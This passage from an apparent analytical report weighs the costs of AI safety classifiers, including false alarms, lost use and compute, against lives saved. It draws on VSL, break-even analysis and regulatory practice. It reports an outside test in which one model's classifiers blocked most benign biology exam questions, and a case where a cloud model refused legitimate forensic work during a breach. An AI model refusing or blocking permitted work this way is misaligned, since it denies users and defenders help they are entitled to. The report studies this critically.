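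How much a user loses when a safeguard flags them also depends on the response. If a fallback model answers instead, the user loses only the difference between the two models' answers. A user whose account is suspended loses much more. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that OpenAI now pauses access to ChatGPT for 24 hours when it warns a user about trying to find child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A user who gets that warning by mistake loses a day's use.

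The example lab's total cost changes with the average loss as follows.

| Loss per wrongly blocked exchange | Probe cascade | 2025-style classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | $151 million | $2.43 billion |
| 10 cents | $160 million | $2.50 billion |
| $1 | $250 million | $3.18 billion |
| $10 | $1.15 billion | $10.0 billion |

For the cascade, blocked use costs as much as compute if each blocked exchange costs $1, and more than everything else combined if each costs over $1.50. For the 2025-style classifiers, compute is so expensive that blocked use exceeds the other costs only above about $3.20 per blocked exchange.

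Once a lab has made its classifiers cheap to run, it may gain more from reducing false positives than from saving more compute. If each blocked exchange costs $10, halving the cascade's false-positive rate would save $500 million a year. That would justify spending up to 5% more on inference, provided recall did not fall.

### About 500 false alarms for each real catch

If one exchange in a million is harmful, the example lab handles 200,000 harmful exchanges a year. A safeguard with 95% recall and a 0.05% false-positive rate catches 190,000 of them but also flags 100 million harmless exchanges, or about 526 false alarms for each real catch.

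Precision is the share of flags that are correct. If π is the share of exchanges that are harmful, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate:

precision = rπ / (rπ + f(1 − π))

Precision here is 0.19%. Raising recall to 100% would still leave 500 false alarms per true positive, while cutting the false-positive rate to 0.005% would leave about 53.

A cascade makes such low rates easier to reach. If the probe sends 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, including nearly all of the harmful exchanges, about one in 55,000 exchanges at that stage is harmful, compared with one in a million across all traffic. The second stage can wrongly flag 0.9% of the harmless exchanges that reach it, and the whole system will still flag only 0.05% of traffic.

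A classifier can have a high AUROC and still be useless at these rates. AUROC, a standard summary score, is the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt higher than a random harmless one. Llorente-Saguer found that a safety classifier with 9 billion parameters had an AUROC of 0.94 but caught only 30% of harmful prompts at a false-positive rate of 1%. It would catch no more than that at 0.05%. A lab should therefore compare safeguards by their recall at the false-positive rate it plans to use.

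Having people check the flags is expensive. At $30 an hour, spending one minute on each of 100 million flags would cost $50 million, the example lab's entire staff budget.

Low precision can still be acceptable. If each false alarm costs a legitimate user 10 cents, these users lose about $53 for each harmful exchange caught, and the cascade's full cost is about $840 per catch. Spending $840 to stop somebody who would have built a weapon is well worth it, but most harmful exchanges would not have led to anything so serious.

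### Precision in OpenAI's child-abuse image classifier

In November 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects CSAM images. In a test on user-uploaded images, OpenAI estimated that the classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones. Newsroom America reports that the new classifier's flags were about twice as likely to be right. This is consistent with OpenAI's estimate, since finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags gives 1.9 times the precision.

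The number of false alarms this removes depends on the old tool's precision. Suppose the old tool flagged 1,000 images, of which 100 were abusive. The new one flags 520, including the same 100, so false alarms fall from 900 to 420. If 500 of the original 1,000 had been abusive, false alarms would fall from 500 to 20. In both cases, recall stays the same and reviewers look at about half as many images, which matters more when the images are traumatic to see.

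Precision also varies between companies using the same classifier. At fal, which hosts image-generation models, reviewers confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unidentified CSAM. At invideo AI, a video-generation company, a quarter of flagged cases led to a ban. A ban is a different outcome from a confirmed image, and the companies' customers may upload very different things. A lab has to measure precision on its own traffic, at the threshold it intends to use.

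OpenAI also broke down recall by race. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that the classifier caught 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups reported. A single recall figure would have hidden this gap. The researchers credit OpenAI with disclosing it and note that no other developer publishes comparable figures.

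### Who loses when a safeguard blocks legitimate work

False alarms are also unevenly distributed. Suppose 0.1% of the example lab's exchanges concern biology, and a safeguard blocks half of those and nothing else. It blocks only 0.05% of all traffic, but a biologist would find the model nearly unusable.

An outside test suggests that something like this happened with Claude Fable 5. *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, which is undated and unsigned, describes sending the model 120 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, 15 in each of eight subjects.

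| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 in each |

The safeguards blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%), including one about natural selection in giraffes. The older Claude Opus 4.8 answered all 120, so an automatic fallback to it would have disrupted these users little. Instead, the test software received an error, which can halt a whole session when several agents are working together.

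Five of the eight subjects were in or near the fields that Fable 5's classifiers cover, so the 36% does not estimate how often the model blocks ordinary users. The test also used only one client program, Claude Code, and Anthropic can change the classifiers at any time. With 15 questions per subject, the evidence that biology questions were blocked more often than virology questions is weak, because a gap that large would occur by chance about 10% of the time. None of the 45 questions in mathematics, philosophy and econometrics were blocked, but the true rate of false alarms there could still be about 6%. Where all 15 questions in a subject were blocked, the true rate for questions like those was very probably above 75%, at least when the test took place.

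Some of these blocks may have been deliberate. A lab can choose a safety margin, blocking requests that are probably harmless so that it misses fewer harmful ones. The biology student would get no answer even if the block was deliberate.

None of the exam's computer security questions were blocked, but they ask about concepts. Security teams can still have reason to complain, because they need help taking apart malicious code or explaining how an attack works. *The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026) uses its title to mean the time defenders lose when a model refuses such work. Its main example is the break-in at Hugging Face, where the company's usual cloud model refused a forensic request during the investigation. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model with published weights, but the switch delayed its response.

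### When blocking adds to the risk

Bianco, who writes for the security company Cisco, argues that refusals favour attackers, who can choose a less restricted model or strip the safety training from one whose weights are public. A security team that depends on a cloud model may have to work by hand in the middle of an attack if the model refuses to help.

The argument is persuasive for emergencies and weaker elsewhere. If freely available models are nearly as good as the restricted ones, as Bianco believes, defenders can switch to them and lose mainly the time it takes to do so. If those models are clearly worse, a refusal hurts defenders more but also hinders attackers more. Defenders are at a particular disadvantage in timing because an attacker can set up a model weeks in advance. Security teams can reduce this disadvantage by keeping a second model ready, as Bianco recommends. Bianco's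 case also rests largely on one incident, at a company with unusual expertise in running open models.

When a lab estimates how much harm a safeguard prevents, it should subtract the harm that defenders would have prevented if the safeguard hadn't blocked them. Suppose a lab wrongly blocks 10 million security exchanges a year, and one in 100,000 would have led to a repair that stopped a $1 million breach. The blocks then allow 100 breaches, which cost $100 million, or $10 per blocked exchange. The engineers who got the refusals might value their lost time at only 10 cents per refusal, so asking them what the refusals cost would miss almost all of the damage. If the safeguard otherwise prevented $200 million of expected harm a year, the breaches would cancel half of that benefit.

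Medical researchers could be in the same position. A safeguard against biological weapons that slows work on vaccines or diagnostic tests leaves people more exposed to natural outbreaks, and perhaps to deliberate ones. But there is much less evidence of actual losses than in cybersecurity. In the Fable 5 test, a safeguard blocked medical exam questions, but that isn't enough to estimate how much research it delayed. Researchers' questions may be closer to the boundary than exam questions, so a safeguard may block them more often. But unlike a team under attack, a researcher can usually take a day to ask a colleague. An AI lab could get a first estimate of the delay by contacting a sample of blocked users in hospitals and laboratories a week later and asking whether they found the answer elsewhere, and how long it took.

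## Valuing lives saved: the value of a statistical life and its limits

A lab can add up a safeguard's costs in dollars, but most of the benefit comes from preventing deaths. To compare the two, the lab has to put a dollar value on reducing the risk of death. Governments have done this for decades with a figure called the value of a statistical life (VSL).

### What the figure means

Suppose 100,000 people each face a 1 in 100,000 risk of dying this year, and each would pay $130 to remove it. Without the payment, one of them would die on average. Together they would pay $13 million to prevent that death, so their value of a statistical life (VSL) is $13 million. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) explains VSL with the same example at $100 each, which gives $10 million.

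The value of a statistical life (VSL) applies to small changes in risk spread over many people. Someone who would pay $130 to remove a 1 in 100,000 risk of death has an implied VSL of $13 million, but hasn't agreed to die for that sum. The same person probably couldn't pay $1.3 million to remove a 1 in 10 risk, and might refuse to accept such a risk for any amount.

HM Treasury's *The Green Book* (2026), the British government's manual for judging spending proposals, excludes emergencies and rescues from the VSL method. If a lab learns that a particular user is about to attempt suicide, VSL is the wrong way to decide whether to help, but the lab can use it beforehand to decide how much to spend on detecting such cases.

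### Wages, surveys and the official figures

Economists infer some VSL estimates from wages. Suppose two jobs are alike except that one carries an extra 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death and pays $1,300 more a year. Workers who take the riskier job accept $1,300 for that risk, which implies a VSL of $13 million. Real studies compare thousands of workers and adjust for differences such as education and industry. Their estimates can still be wrong if workers misjudge the risks, or if the dangerous jobs are also unpleasant in ways the data don't record.

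Surveys ask people what they would pay to avoid a risk of death. They can cover risks that no wage reflects, such as an epidemic, but people are bad at answering questions about tiny probabilities. If they offer $130 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 risk and the same amount to avoid a 1 in 10,000 risk, the first answer implies a VSL of $13 million and the second $1.3 million. HM Treasury recommends surveys only where robust evidence from behaviour is unavailable.

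The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), with figures updated in March 2026, sets VSL at $14.2 million, up from $9.1 million for 2012. Kearsley (2026), in *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026*, gives the US health department's central figure as $14.1 million, with a range from $6.6 million to $21.5 million. The department started from a review of published studies, whose estimates ran from $4.2 million to $13.7 million in 2013 dollars. It then applied the method in Robinson, Baxter and Raich (2021), in *Updating Value per Statistical Life (VSL) Estimates for Inflation*:

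new VSL = old VSL × (growth in prices) × (growth in real income)^ε

Here ε is the income elasticity, the percentage by which VSL rises when income rises by 1%. The department assumes ε is 1, so VSL rises in proportion to income. Together the two adjustments have added about 55% since 2013. The round $13 million figure is therefore about 8% too low for the United States, which hardly matters given the width of the range.

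Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, uses a much lower number. Its *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, updated in November 2026, puts the cost of a fatal injury at £2,264,000, of which £570,000 is financial, such as lost output. At $1.30 to the pound, the total is about $3 million, roughly a fifth of the US figure. Lower incomes explain only part of the gap. US agencies have relied heavily on wage studies, whereas the British figures derive from surveys, and TRL's *Improving Our Understanding of Cost of Injuries on the Road* notes that the method for estimating willingness to pay has not changed since 1997. The gap probably has more to do with these methods than with how much British people and Americans value staying alive.

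### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis finds the smallest risk reduction that would make a safeguard worth its cost:

Δp = C / (D × V)

Here C is the safeguard's yearly cost, D is the number of deaths in the event it is meant to prevent, V is the VSL, and Δp is the required cut in the event's yearly probability. For the example lab, the probe cascade costs $160 million a year and the 2025-style classifiers cost about $2.5 billion. At $13 million per life, an event that kills 10,000 people does $130 billion of harm. The cascade is worth its cost if it cuts the event's yearly probability by 160 million divided by 130 billion, or about 1 in 812.

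| Value per life | Cascade, 10,000 deaths | 2025-style classifiers, 10,000 deaths | Cascade, 1 million deaths | 2025-style classifiers, 1 million deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $3 million (roughly the British figure) | 1 in 188 | 1 in 12 | 1 in 19,000 | 1 in 1,200 |
| $6.6 million (US health department, low) | 1 in 412 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 41,000 | 1 in 2,600 |
| $13 million | 1 in 812 | 1 in 52 | 1 in 81,000 | 1 in 5,200 |
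| $21.5 million (US health department, high) | 1 in 1,344 | 1 in 86 | 1 in 134,000 | 1 in 8,600 |

The thresholds vary by a factor of about seven depending on the VSL and by a factor of 100 depending on the event. A lab that spends weeks debating the VSL is therefore working on one of the smaller uncertainties.

The thresholds also depend on the cost estimate. If each wrongly blocked exchange costs a user $10 instead of 10 cents, the cascade has to cut the yearly probability of the 10,000-death event by 1 in 113.

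At $13 million per life, the cascade has to prevent about 12.3 expected deaths a year across all kinds of event combined, and the 2025-style classifiers about 192.

Suppose the lab's advisers can agree only on wide ranges. They put the yearly chance of a model-assisted attack that kills 10,000 people between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, and the chance of one that kills a million between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. They also think the cascade would prevent a fifth of these attacks. At the bottom of both ranges, the cascade would prevent 2 expected deaths a year from the smaller attack and 20 from the larger one. That total of 22 exceeds 12.3, so the advisers can recommend the cascade without settling their disagreement.

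Break-even analysis is safer than guessing the probabilities outright. A lab that says a safeguard cuts a risk from 0.5% to 0.3% has invented both numbers, and someone who wants a particular answer can easily choose numbers that produce it. The break-even threshold, the smallest cut in risk that would justify the safeguard, depends on the cost, the death toll and the VSL, which outsiders can check or vary. People still have to judge whether the safeguard cuts the risk by at least that much, but they don't have to estimate the exact reduction.

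A low threshold can make the test look easier to pass than it is, because a safeguard can't remove more risk than exists. If the cascade prevents a fifth of the 10,000-death attacks, those attacks alone justify it only if their yearly probability is at least 1 in 162.

When a lab chooses between designs, it should compare the extra cost with the extra deaths prevented. The 2025-style classifiers cost $2.34 billion more than the cascade, so they would have to prevent another 180 expected deaths a year to justify the difference. Cunningham and colleagues' red-teaming gives no reason to think they would prevent any more deaths than the cascade.

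### When many people die at once

Economists estimate VSL from small risks that people face separately. A pandemic kills many people at once, closes schools, fills hospitals and leaves survivors without the people they depended on. Multiplying VSL by the number of deaths omits these other losses.

A catastrophe's economic losses may be smaller relative to its deaths than they seem. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, puts US deaths from Covid-19 at 1.3 million and the economic loss at nearly 4% of GDP, about $0.8 trillion. At $13 million each, the deaths come to about $17 trillion, so the lost output would add only about 5%. This comparison would not hold for an event that destroyed a country's ability to govern or feed itself. A lab can add such losses as separate dollar amounts, which makes its assumption about their size easier to see than raising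 the VSL would.

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) showed that a society facing several possible catastrophes should not necessarily avert them all, even if each is worth averting on its own, because paying to avert one leaves less money for averting the others. This matters for programmes that cost several percent of GDP, but a $160 million safeguard is too small for it to make a difference.

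The individual risks are also far smaller than those in any survey. If an attack would kill 10,000 people and everyone in a world of 8 billion were equally likely to be a victim, cutting its yearly probability by 1 in 812 would lower each person's risk by 1 in 650 million. At a VSL of $13 million, that reduction is worth 2 cents a person. Nobody knows from experience whether 2 cents is the right price for so small a change, so the calculation depends on the assumption that willingness to pay keeps shrinking in proportion to the risk.

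### Users in richer and poorer countries

Poorer people can pay less for safety, so estimates of VSL are lower in poorer countries. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* (Pega, Momen and colleagues, 2026) covered 182 countries and found an average VSL of 3.76 million international dollars, a unit that adjusts for differences in prices. If VSL is proportional to income, a country with a tenth of US income would have a VSL of $1.3 million. A lab that applied national figures could find a safeguard worth running for Americans but not for Malawians.

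A poor country's government has a sensible reason to use its own value of a statistical life. If it had to spend as much on road safety per life saved as the American value would justify, it would have less left for food and medicine. When a lab in California pays for the safeguard, this reason applies only to the burdens that people in the poorer country bear themselves, such as higher prices or blocked requests.

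A single value for everyone is easier to defend. The US health department already uses a population average domestically. If the example lab used the global average for everyone and treated international dollars as ordinary dollars, the cascade would have to cut the probability of the 10,000-death event by 1 in 235 instead of 1 in 812. Pega and colleagues also advise analysts to show how the benefits and costs fall on different populations, since an average doesn't show this.

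### Harms other than death

Most of the harm that a bad reply does to someone in distress is not fatal. Health economists measure such harm in quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), where one QALY is a year in perfect health. If two people each gain a year at 50% quality of life, they gain one QALY between them (Regulatory Policy Committee, *How should Government choose between different life-saving policy options?*, 2025). British government appraisals value a QALY at £70,000, while the US health department's central figure is $726,000 if it discounts future years at 3%.

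Suppose bad replies prolong a user's depression by three months and lower their quality of life by 0.3 during that time. The loss is 0.3 × 0.25, or 0.075 QALYs, worth about $54,000 at the US value and £5,250 at the British one. A safeguard that cost as much as the cascade would break even if it prevented about 2,900 such episodes a year at the US value, or 23,000 at the British one.

Age makes these valuations harder. Kearsley divides the $14.1 million VSL by a 40-year-old's discounted remaining years (23.1) to get $611,000 per year of life. On that basis, preventing the death of someone with ten years left is worth about $5.2 million, and preventing a teenager's suicide is worth more than the standard VSL. Under US guidance from 2003, VSL itself should not vary by age, according to the Congressional Research Service's *How Agencies Monetize “Statistical Lives” Expected to Be Saved By Regulations*.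 When the US consumer safety agency proposed doubling VSL for children, the economist W. Kip Viscusi objected in a comment quoted in the Federal Register (2026) that the approach had "no sound rationale".

The Regulatory Policy Committee notes that QALYs can undervalue treatment for disabled or older people who may never return to perfect health. A lab that used QALYs mechanically would give less weight to protecting a user with a chronic illness, which few people would accept as fair.

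Cyberattacks often do damage that already has a price, such as stolen money or days of lost work, but some harms have no good price. A child whose abuse images circulate, for example, suffers a loss that neither lost income nor a few QALYs describes. HM Treasury notes that analysts typically assess defence proposals by cost-effectiveness because they cannot easily express peace and security in money. A lab can treat harms without a good price the same way, by setting the protection it wants and looking for the least costly way to get it.

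### Very small and unknown probabilities

Expected harm depends on how quickly events become rarer as they become larger. Suppose an attack that kills 10,000 people has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. The table compares a world in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack 5 times rarer with one in which it makes an attack 20 times rarer.

| Deaths in the attack | Expected deaths a year, if 5 times rarer | Expected deaths a year, if 20 times rarer |
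|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 | 20 | 5 |
| 1 million | 40 | 2.5 |
| 10 million | 80 | 1.25 |
| 100 million | 160 | 0.6 |
| 1 billion | 320 | 0.3 |
| Total | 630 | about 20 |

At $13 million per life, the cascade would have to prevent 2% of these deaths in the first world and about 63% in the second. Both worlds have the same risk of a 10,000-death attack, and no lab has the data to distinguish them. In the first world, half of the expected deaths come from the event people know least about.

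Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that this kind of uncertainty can make cost-benefit analysis break down. His argument, known as the dismal theorem, needs two assumptions. First, people have to infer how bad the future could be from limited data, which leaves a fat tail, meaning that probability falls slowly as outcomes get worse. Second, the harm from each additional loss grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

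In a common formula for welfare, −1/c, where c is consumption, each halving of consumption doubles the harm. If each halving is more than half as likely as the one before, it adds more expected harm than the last, and the total is infinite. Society should then give up almost everything it has today to be slightly better off in the worst future. Weitzman avoided an infinite result by putting a finite value on civilization, which he compared to a VSL. But the result depends heavily on that value, which can't be estimated from wage studies.

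Nordhaus (2011) replied in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the theorem holds only under special conditions. A society with unlimited aversion to ruin would have to pay enormous sums to avoid tiny risks. Pindyck (2011) showed in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* that if the harm has an upper limit, a fat tail need not justify more spending than a thin one.

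The replies answer the objection about infinity convincingly. People accept small risks of death for modest pay, which they would not do if they put an infinite value on their lives, and an attack cannot kill more people than are alive. But the replies don't settle which column of the table a lab should use. The most useful precaution is to repeat the calculation without the largest events. If a safeguard passes only when the billion-death row is included, the lab should know that its decision depends on a guess about that row.

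### Human extinction and Jones's estimate

Jones asked how much society should spend to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. In the model, people divide their income between consumption and risk reduction for ten years, after which extinction either happens or doesn't. The probability of extinction is:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here x is spending and δ₀ is the risk with no spending, which Jones sets at 1%. φ, the share of that risk that spending could remove, is one half. Jones sets α, the effectiveness of spending, so that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Jones values each existing American life at $10 million, about 180 times average yearly consumption, and gives no weight to future generations.

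At the best level of spending, the last dollar spent on safety does as much good as the last dollar consumed. This gives:

s / (1 − s) = η × δ × v

The share of income spent on safety is s, v is the value of remaining life divided by yearly consumption, and the elasticity η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1% more. With a deliberately low η of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a v of 180, the product of the three is 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 2% of GDP a year. In the full model's baseline case, society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%.

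This figure varies a good deal when a single assumption changes. It falls to 8.3% if each life is worth $5 million and to 5.9% if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about future generations equal in number to the present population. If the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, the best amount is zero, because even the first dollar reduces the risk too little to be worth spending.

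Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP, and it was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones called the right number "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

The case for spending much more is fairly strong, but the percentages are not reliable enough to set a budget. No data support the assumed effectiveness of spending, which helps determine whether the best level of spending is large or zero. Each simulation also calculates the best spending for a world whose risks are known, whereas a society has to choose one amount without knowing its risks. That amount need not equal the simulations' average of 8.1%.

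A lab also can't use the model to decide which safeguard to buy. At the global average VSL, the deaths of all 8 billion people would be a loss of about $30 quadrillion, so the cascade would pay for itself if it cut the yearly probability of extinction by 1 in 188 million. Someone could claim that almost any safeguard does that, and nobody could show otherwise. Counting the people who might live later would lower the threshold further. For extinction, a lab learns more by comparing how much each safeguard would reduce the risk for the same money.

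### The objection to pricing life

Many people think it is wrong to put a price on life. Money cannot replace a person's life, so it seems wrong to let enough small conveniences outweigh a death. Consent is also a problem. Workers in wage studies chose their dangerous jobs and get extra pay for them, but someone who dies in an epidemic that a model helped to start had no choice and received nothing.

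The usual reply is that every safety budget puts an implicit price on preventing a death. If a lab turns down a safeguard that costs $2.5 billion a year and would prevent 100 expected deaths a year, it is acting as though preventing each death is worth less than $25 million. Refusing to name the figure doesn't change the decision, but it makes inconsistencies harder to notice. A lab might spend $50 million per expected death averted on one product while refusing to spend $1 million per expected death averted on another, and it could save more lives by moving money from the first to the second.

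Leaving the figure out can also bias the decision. HM Treasury warns that doing so would "effectively treat human safety as having zero value". According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *EPA Ceased Monetization of Public Health Benefits in Air Regulations* (2026), in January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, saying its earlier figures had given "false precision". Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* counters that regulatory analysis has always involved uncertainty, and defends VSL as the best method for valuing deaths averted. A range such as $6.6 million to $21.5 million shows the uncertainty without leaving a blank that decision-makers could easily read as zero next to a precise computing bill.

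The reply answers the claim that a lab can avoid pricing life, but not the objection about consent. If a lab leaves out a safeguard because it fails the break-even test, the people exposed to the remaining risk still never agreed to it.

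## How regulators weigh cost against safety

People who live near a chemical plant or fly in an airliner don't negotiate the remaining risk with the company. Legislatures, regulators and courts decide how much protection the company must provide, and they differ on how far cost can limit it. Under some rules, companies don't have to adopt a safety measure that costs more than it saves. Others require a minimum level of protection whatever the cost, or make companies spend several times the expected benefit.

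### US regulatory analysis under Circular A-4

Circular A-4 is the guidance that the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) gives federal agencies for analysing major rules. An agency starts with a baseline, its best forecast of the world without the rule. It then compares several alternatives, normally including one stricter and one looser than the option it prefers, and calculates how much each increase in strictness adds to costs and benefits.

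The steps matter because a rule can easily pass a cost-benefit test as a whole even when its strictest part isn't worth the money. The example lab's probe cascade sends 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier, and each additional percentage point costs up to $25 million a year. Sending 10% would cost about $112 million more. At $13 million per life, the lab would have to prevent nearly 9 more expected deaths a year than it does now to justify that expense. Sending only 3% would save about $62 million, which is worthwhile if it leads to fewer than 5 additional expected deaths a year.

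Agencies also discount future effects, dividing an effect n years away by (1 + r)^n, where r is the yearly discount rate. The circular uses rates of 3% and 7%. A $1 billion loss in 30 years counts as $412 million today at 3% and $131 million at 7%. The choice of rate matters little for most AI safeguards, because a lab pays for a year of screening and gets the protection in the same year, but it would matter for an attack whose damage lasted decades.

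A US federal agency has to show that a rule's benefits justify its costs, and the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), checks its analysis. If the rule's effects exceed $1 billion a year, OMB's Circular A-4 requires the agency to give probability distributions for the main uncertainties. If the agency can't put a number on an important benefit, the circular recommends break-even analysis, which means calculating how large the benefit would have to be to justify the costs.

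The version of Circular A-4 in force dates from 2003. OMB replaced it in 2023 but reinstated it in February 2025 and rescinded the newer version, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. President Trump had ordered the change by executive order (Federal Register, 2025). The 2023 version had replaced the 7% rate with one that started at 2% and fell to 1.1% for effects more than a century away, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. At 2%, the loss in 30 years would count as $552 million, about four times its value at 7%. OMB's director also restored the 1992 version of a companion circular on discount rates (Vought, 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*).

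The same executive order tells agencies to identify ten existing rules for repeal whenever they propose a new one. It also required the total cost of new rules in fiscal year 2025, minus the savings from repeals, to be well below zero. The limit doesn't account for benefits, so it can block a rule whose benefits are many times its cost. A lab does something similar if it gives its safety team a fixed share of computing power without considering what a larger share would achieve.

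OIRA went further in an October 2025 memo. According to The Regulatory Review's *Another Blow to Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2025), the memo cut the time for reviewing deregulation from 90 days to 28 and listed benefits of deregulation that agencies need not quantify, such as greater private freedom. A critic in the Yale Journal on Regulation objects that agencies have presumably already counted that freedom as part of each regulation's cost. The objection is sound, and labs could double-count in the same way. A lab that has estimated what blocked users lose should not count their loss of freedom again.

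### Leaving health benefits out of the sum

In January 2026, the EPA stopped putting dollar values on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, starting with a rule on gas turbines. The agency's formal analysis covered only compliance costs and savings, according to Taft's *EPA Tightens NOx Standards for New Stationary Combustion Turbines*. The EPA still estimates the tons of pollution avoided, and it told the public that it would resume monetizing these benefits when it was "confident enough in the modeling", as quoted in the newspaper The Republic. It is considering other techniques in the meantime, according to Arnold & Porter's *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026).

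Using the break-even analysis described in Circular A-4, the EPA could have published how many deaths its turbine rule would need to prevent to justify its cost, without an exact estimate of the health benefits. Health Policy Watch's *Monetary Cost of Air Pollution's Health Impacts Dropped from EPA Assessments* puts the rule's cost to industry at about $22.6 million a year. At the US Department of Transportation's value of $14.2 million per life, the rule would break even if it prevented 1.6 deaths a year.

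The law probably allows the EPA to leave the benefits out. Jeff Holmstead, who once ran its air office, said that the agency must consider both costs and benefits but that there is no enforceable rule for how to do so (Bracewell 2026). The sums can be large. When the EPA repealed standards for cars and power plants, outside researchers estimated the harm from the additional air pollution at about $780 billion (Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding*).

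### Break-even analysis for homeland security

Homeland security agencies have nothing for terrorism comparable to the EPA's decades of data on how pollution affects health, since large attacks are rare and nobody knows how many would happen without a given rule. OMB asked the public for ideas on analysing such rules in its *Draft Report to Congress on the Costs and Benefits of Federal Regulation* (2003). Since then, agencies have usually used break-even analysis, in which they estimate the loss from one or more attack scenarios and work out how many such attacks the rule must prevent to justify its cost. To break even, a rule that costs $350 million a year has to prevent a $3.5 billion attack every ten years, or a $35 billion attack every century.

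In *Using Probabilistic Terrorism Risk Modeling for Regulatory Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2008), RAND researchers Willis and LaTourrette studied a rule requiring travellers who enter the United States by land to carry a passport or similar document. An insurance-industry model put expected terrorism losses at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued deaths and injuries. To justify its cost, the rule would have to cut those losses by 7% to 13%. The required cut rose to between 14% and 26% if the true risk was half the model's estimate, and fell to between 3.5% and 6.6% if it was twice the estimate.

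These results narrow the argument, but they don't settle the hardest question, which is whether checking passports reduces terrorism losses by 7%, or at all. The agency has to make the case that it does, and in practice it can usually find experts who consider a small percentage plausible.

Break-even analysis is more convincing when it counts against a measure. Mueller and Stewart, in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011), calculated that to break even, the increase in US security spending after 2001 would have to prevent 1,667 attacks a year like the one attempted in Times Square in 2010. That is more than four a day, and readers can see that the true rate was lower without knowing what it was.

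The method also tends to overstate benefits when attackers can choose another target. If guards at an airport cause a bomber to attack a train station instead, the airport's analysis counts a prevented attack even though the country has gained little. An AI lab can overstate the benefit of its classifiers in the same way when a blocked attacker moves to a less protected model.

### The two tiers of US nuclear regulation

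Under the Atomic Energy Act, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must ensure that nuclear plants provide "adequate protection" of public health and safety, whatever the cost, before it applies any cost-benefit test. A licence applicant must show that its plant meets this standard, using engineering analysis of how equipment could fail and what would follow.

Once a plant has its licence, the burden of proof moves to the regulator. The NRC's backfit rule requires the agency to justify any change it wants to impose on an existing plant that isn't needed for adequate protection or to make the plant comply with existing requirements. The NRC must show that the change would substantially increase safety and that the increase justifies the cost. A change that improves safety only slightly fails this test even if it costs almost nothing.

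A court forced the NRC to keep the tiers separate. A 1985 version of the rule would have let the agency consider cost when deciding what adequate protection required. The Union of Concerned Scientists challenged it, and a federal appeals court struck it down in 1987. The NRC adopted a corrected version the next year. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations within 18 months, but an executive order cannot remove the adequate-protection standard from the Act.

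The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) handles rare catastrophes partly through numerical goals. One is that a reactor's core should be damaged no more than once in 10,000 years of operation. With about 94 reactors running, the United States could meet that goal and still expect such an accident roughly once a century. Containment buildings are meant to keep most of these accidents from becoming disasters for the public.

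The NRC also calculates the expected harm an upgrade would prevent, and the dollar value is surprisingly small for rare accidents. Suppose an accident would expose the surrounding population to a total of 1 million person-rem of radiation, enough to cause several hundred fatal cancers, and an upgrade cuts its yearly probability by 1 in 100,000. The upgrade prevents an expected 10 person-rem a year. The NRC values each person-rem at about $5,200, so the health benefit is $52,000 a year, not counting the benefit of avoiding land contamination. The health benefit alone would not justify a $15 million upgrade.

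After the 2011 Fukushima disaster, staff at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended that about 30 reactors with similar designs install filters on their emergency vents, at a cost of roughly $15 million each. The calculated benefits were lower than the costs, but the staff argued that the calculation left out the value of another layer of defence when so much was uncertain. The commissioners declined to order the filters in 2013, and in 2015 they abandoned a rule that would have required them. But they needed no cost justification for equipment and plans to keep reactors cool after a loss of power, because they had treated those upgrades as necessary for adequate protection.

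The strength of this system is that a low probability estimate cannot be used to justify waiving the minimum. But the law never defines adequate protection precisely, which is a weakness because much depends on whether the commissioners put a measure in the first tier or the second.

### ALARP and gross disproportion in Britain

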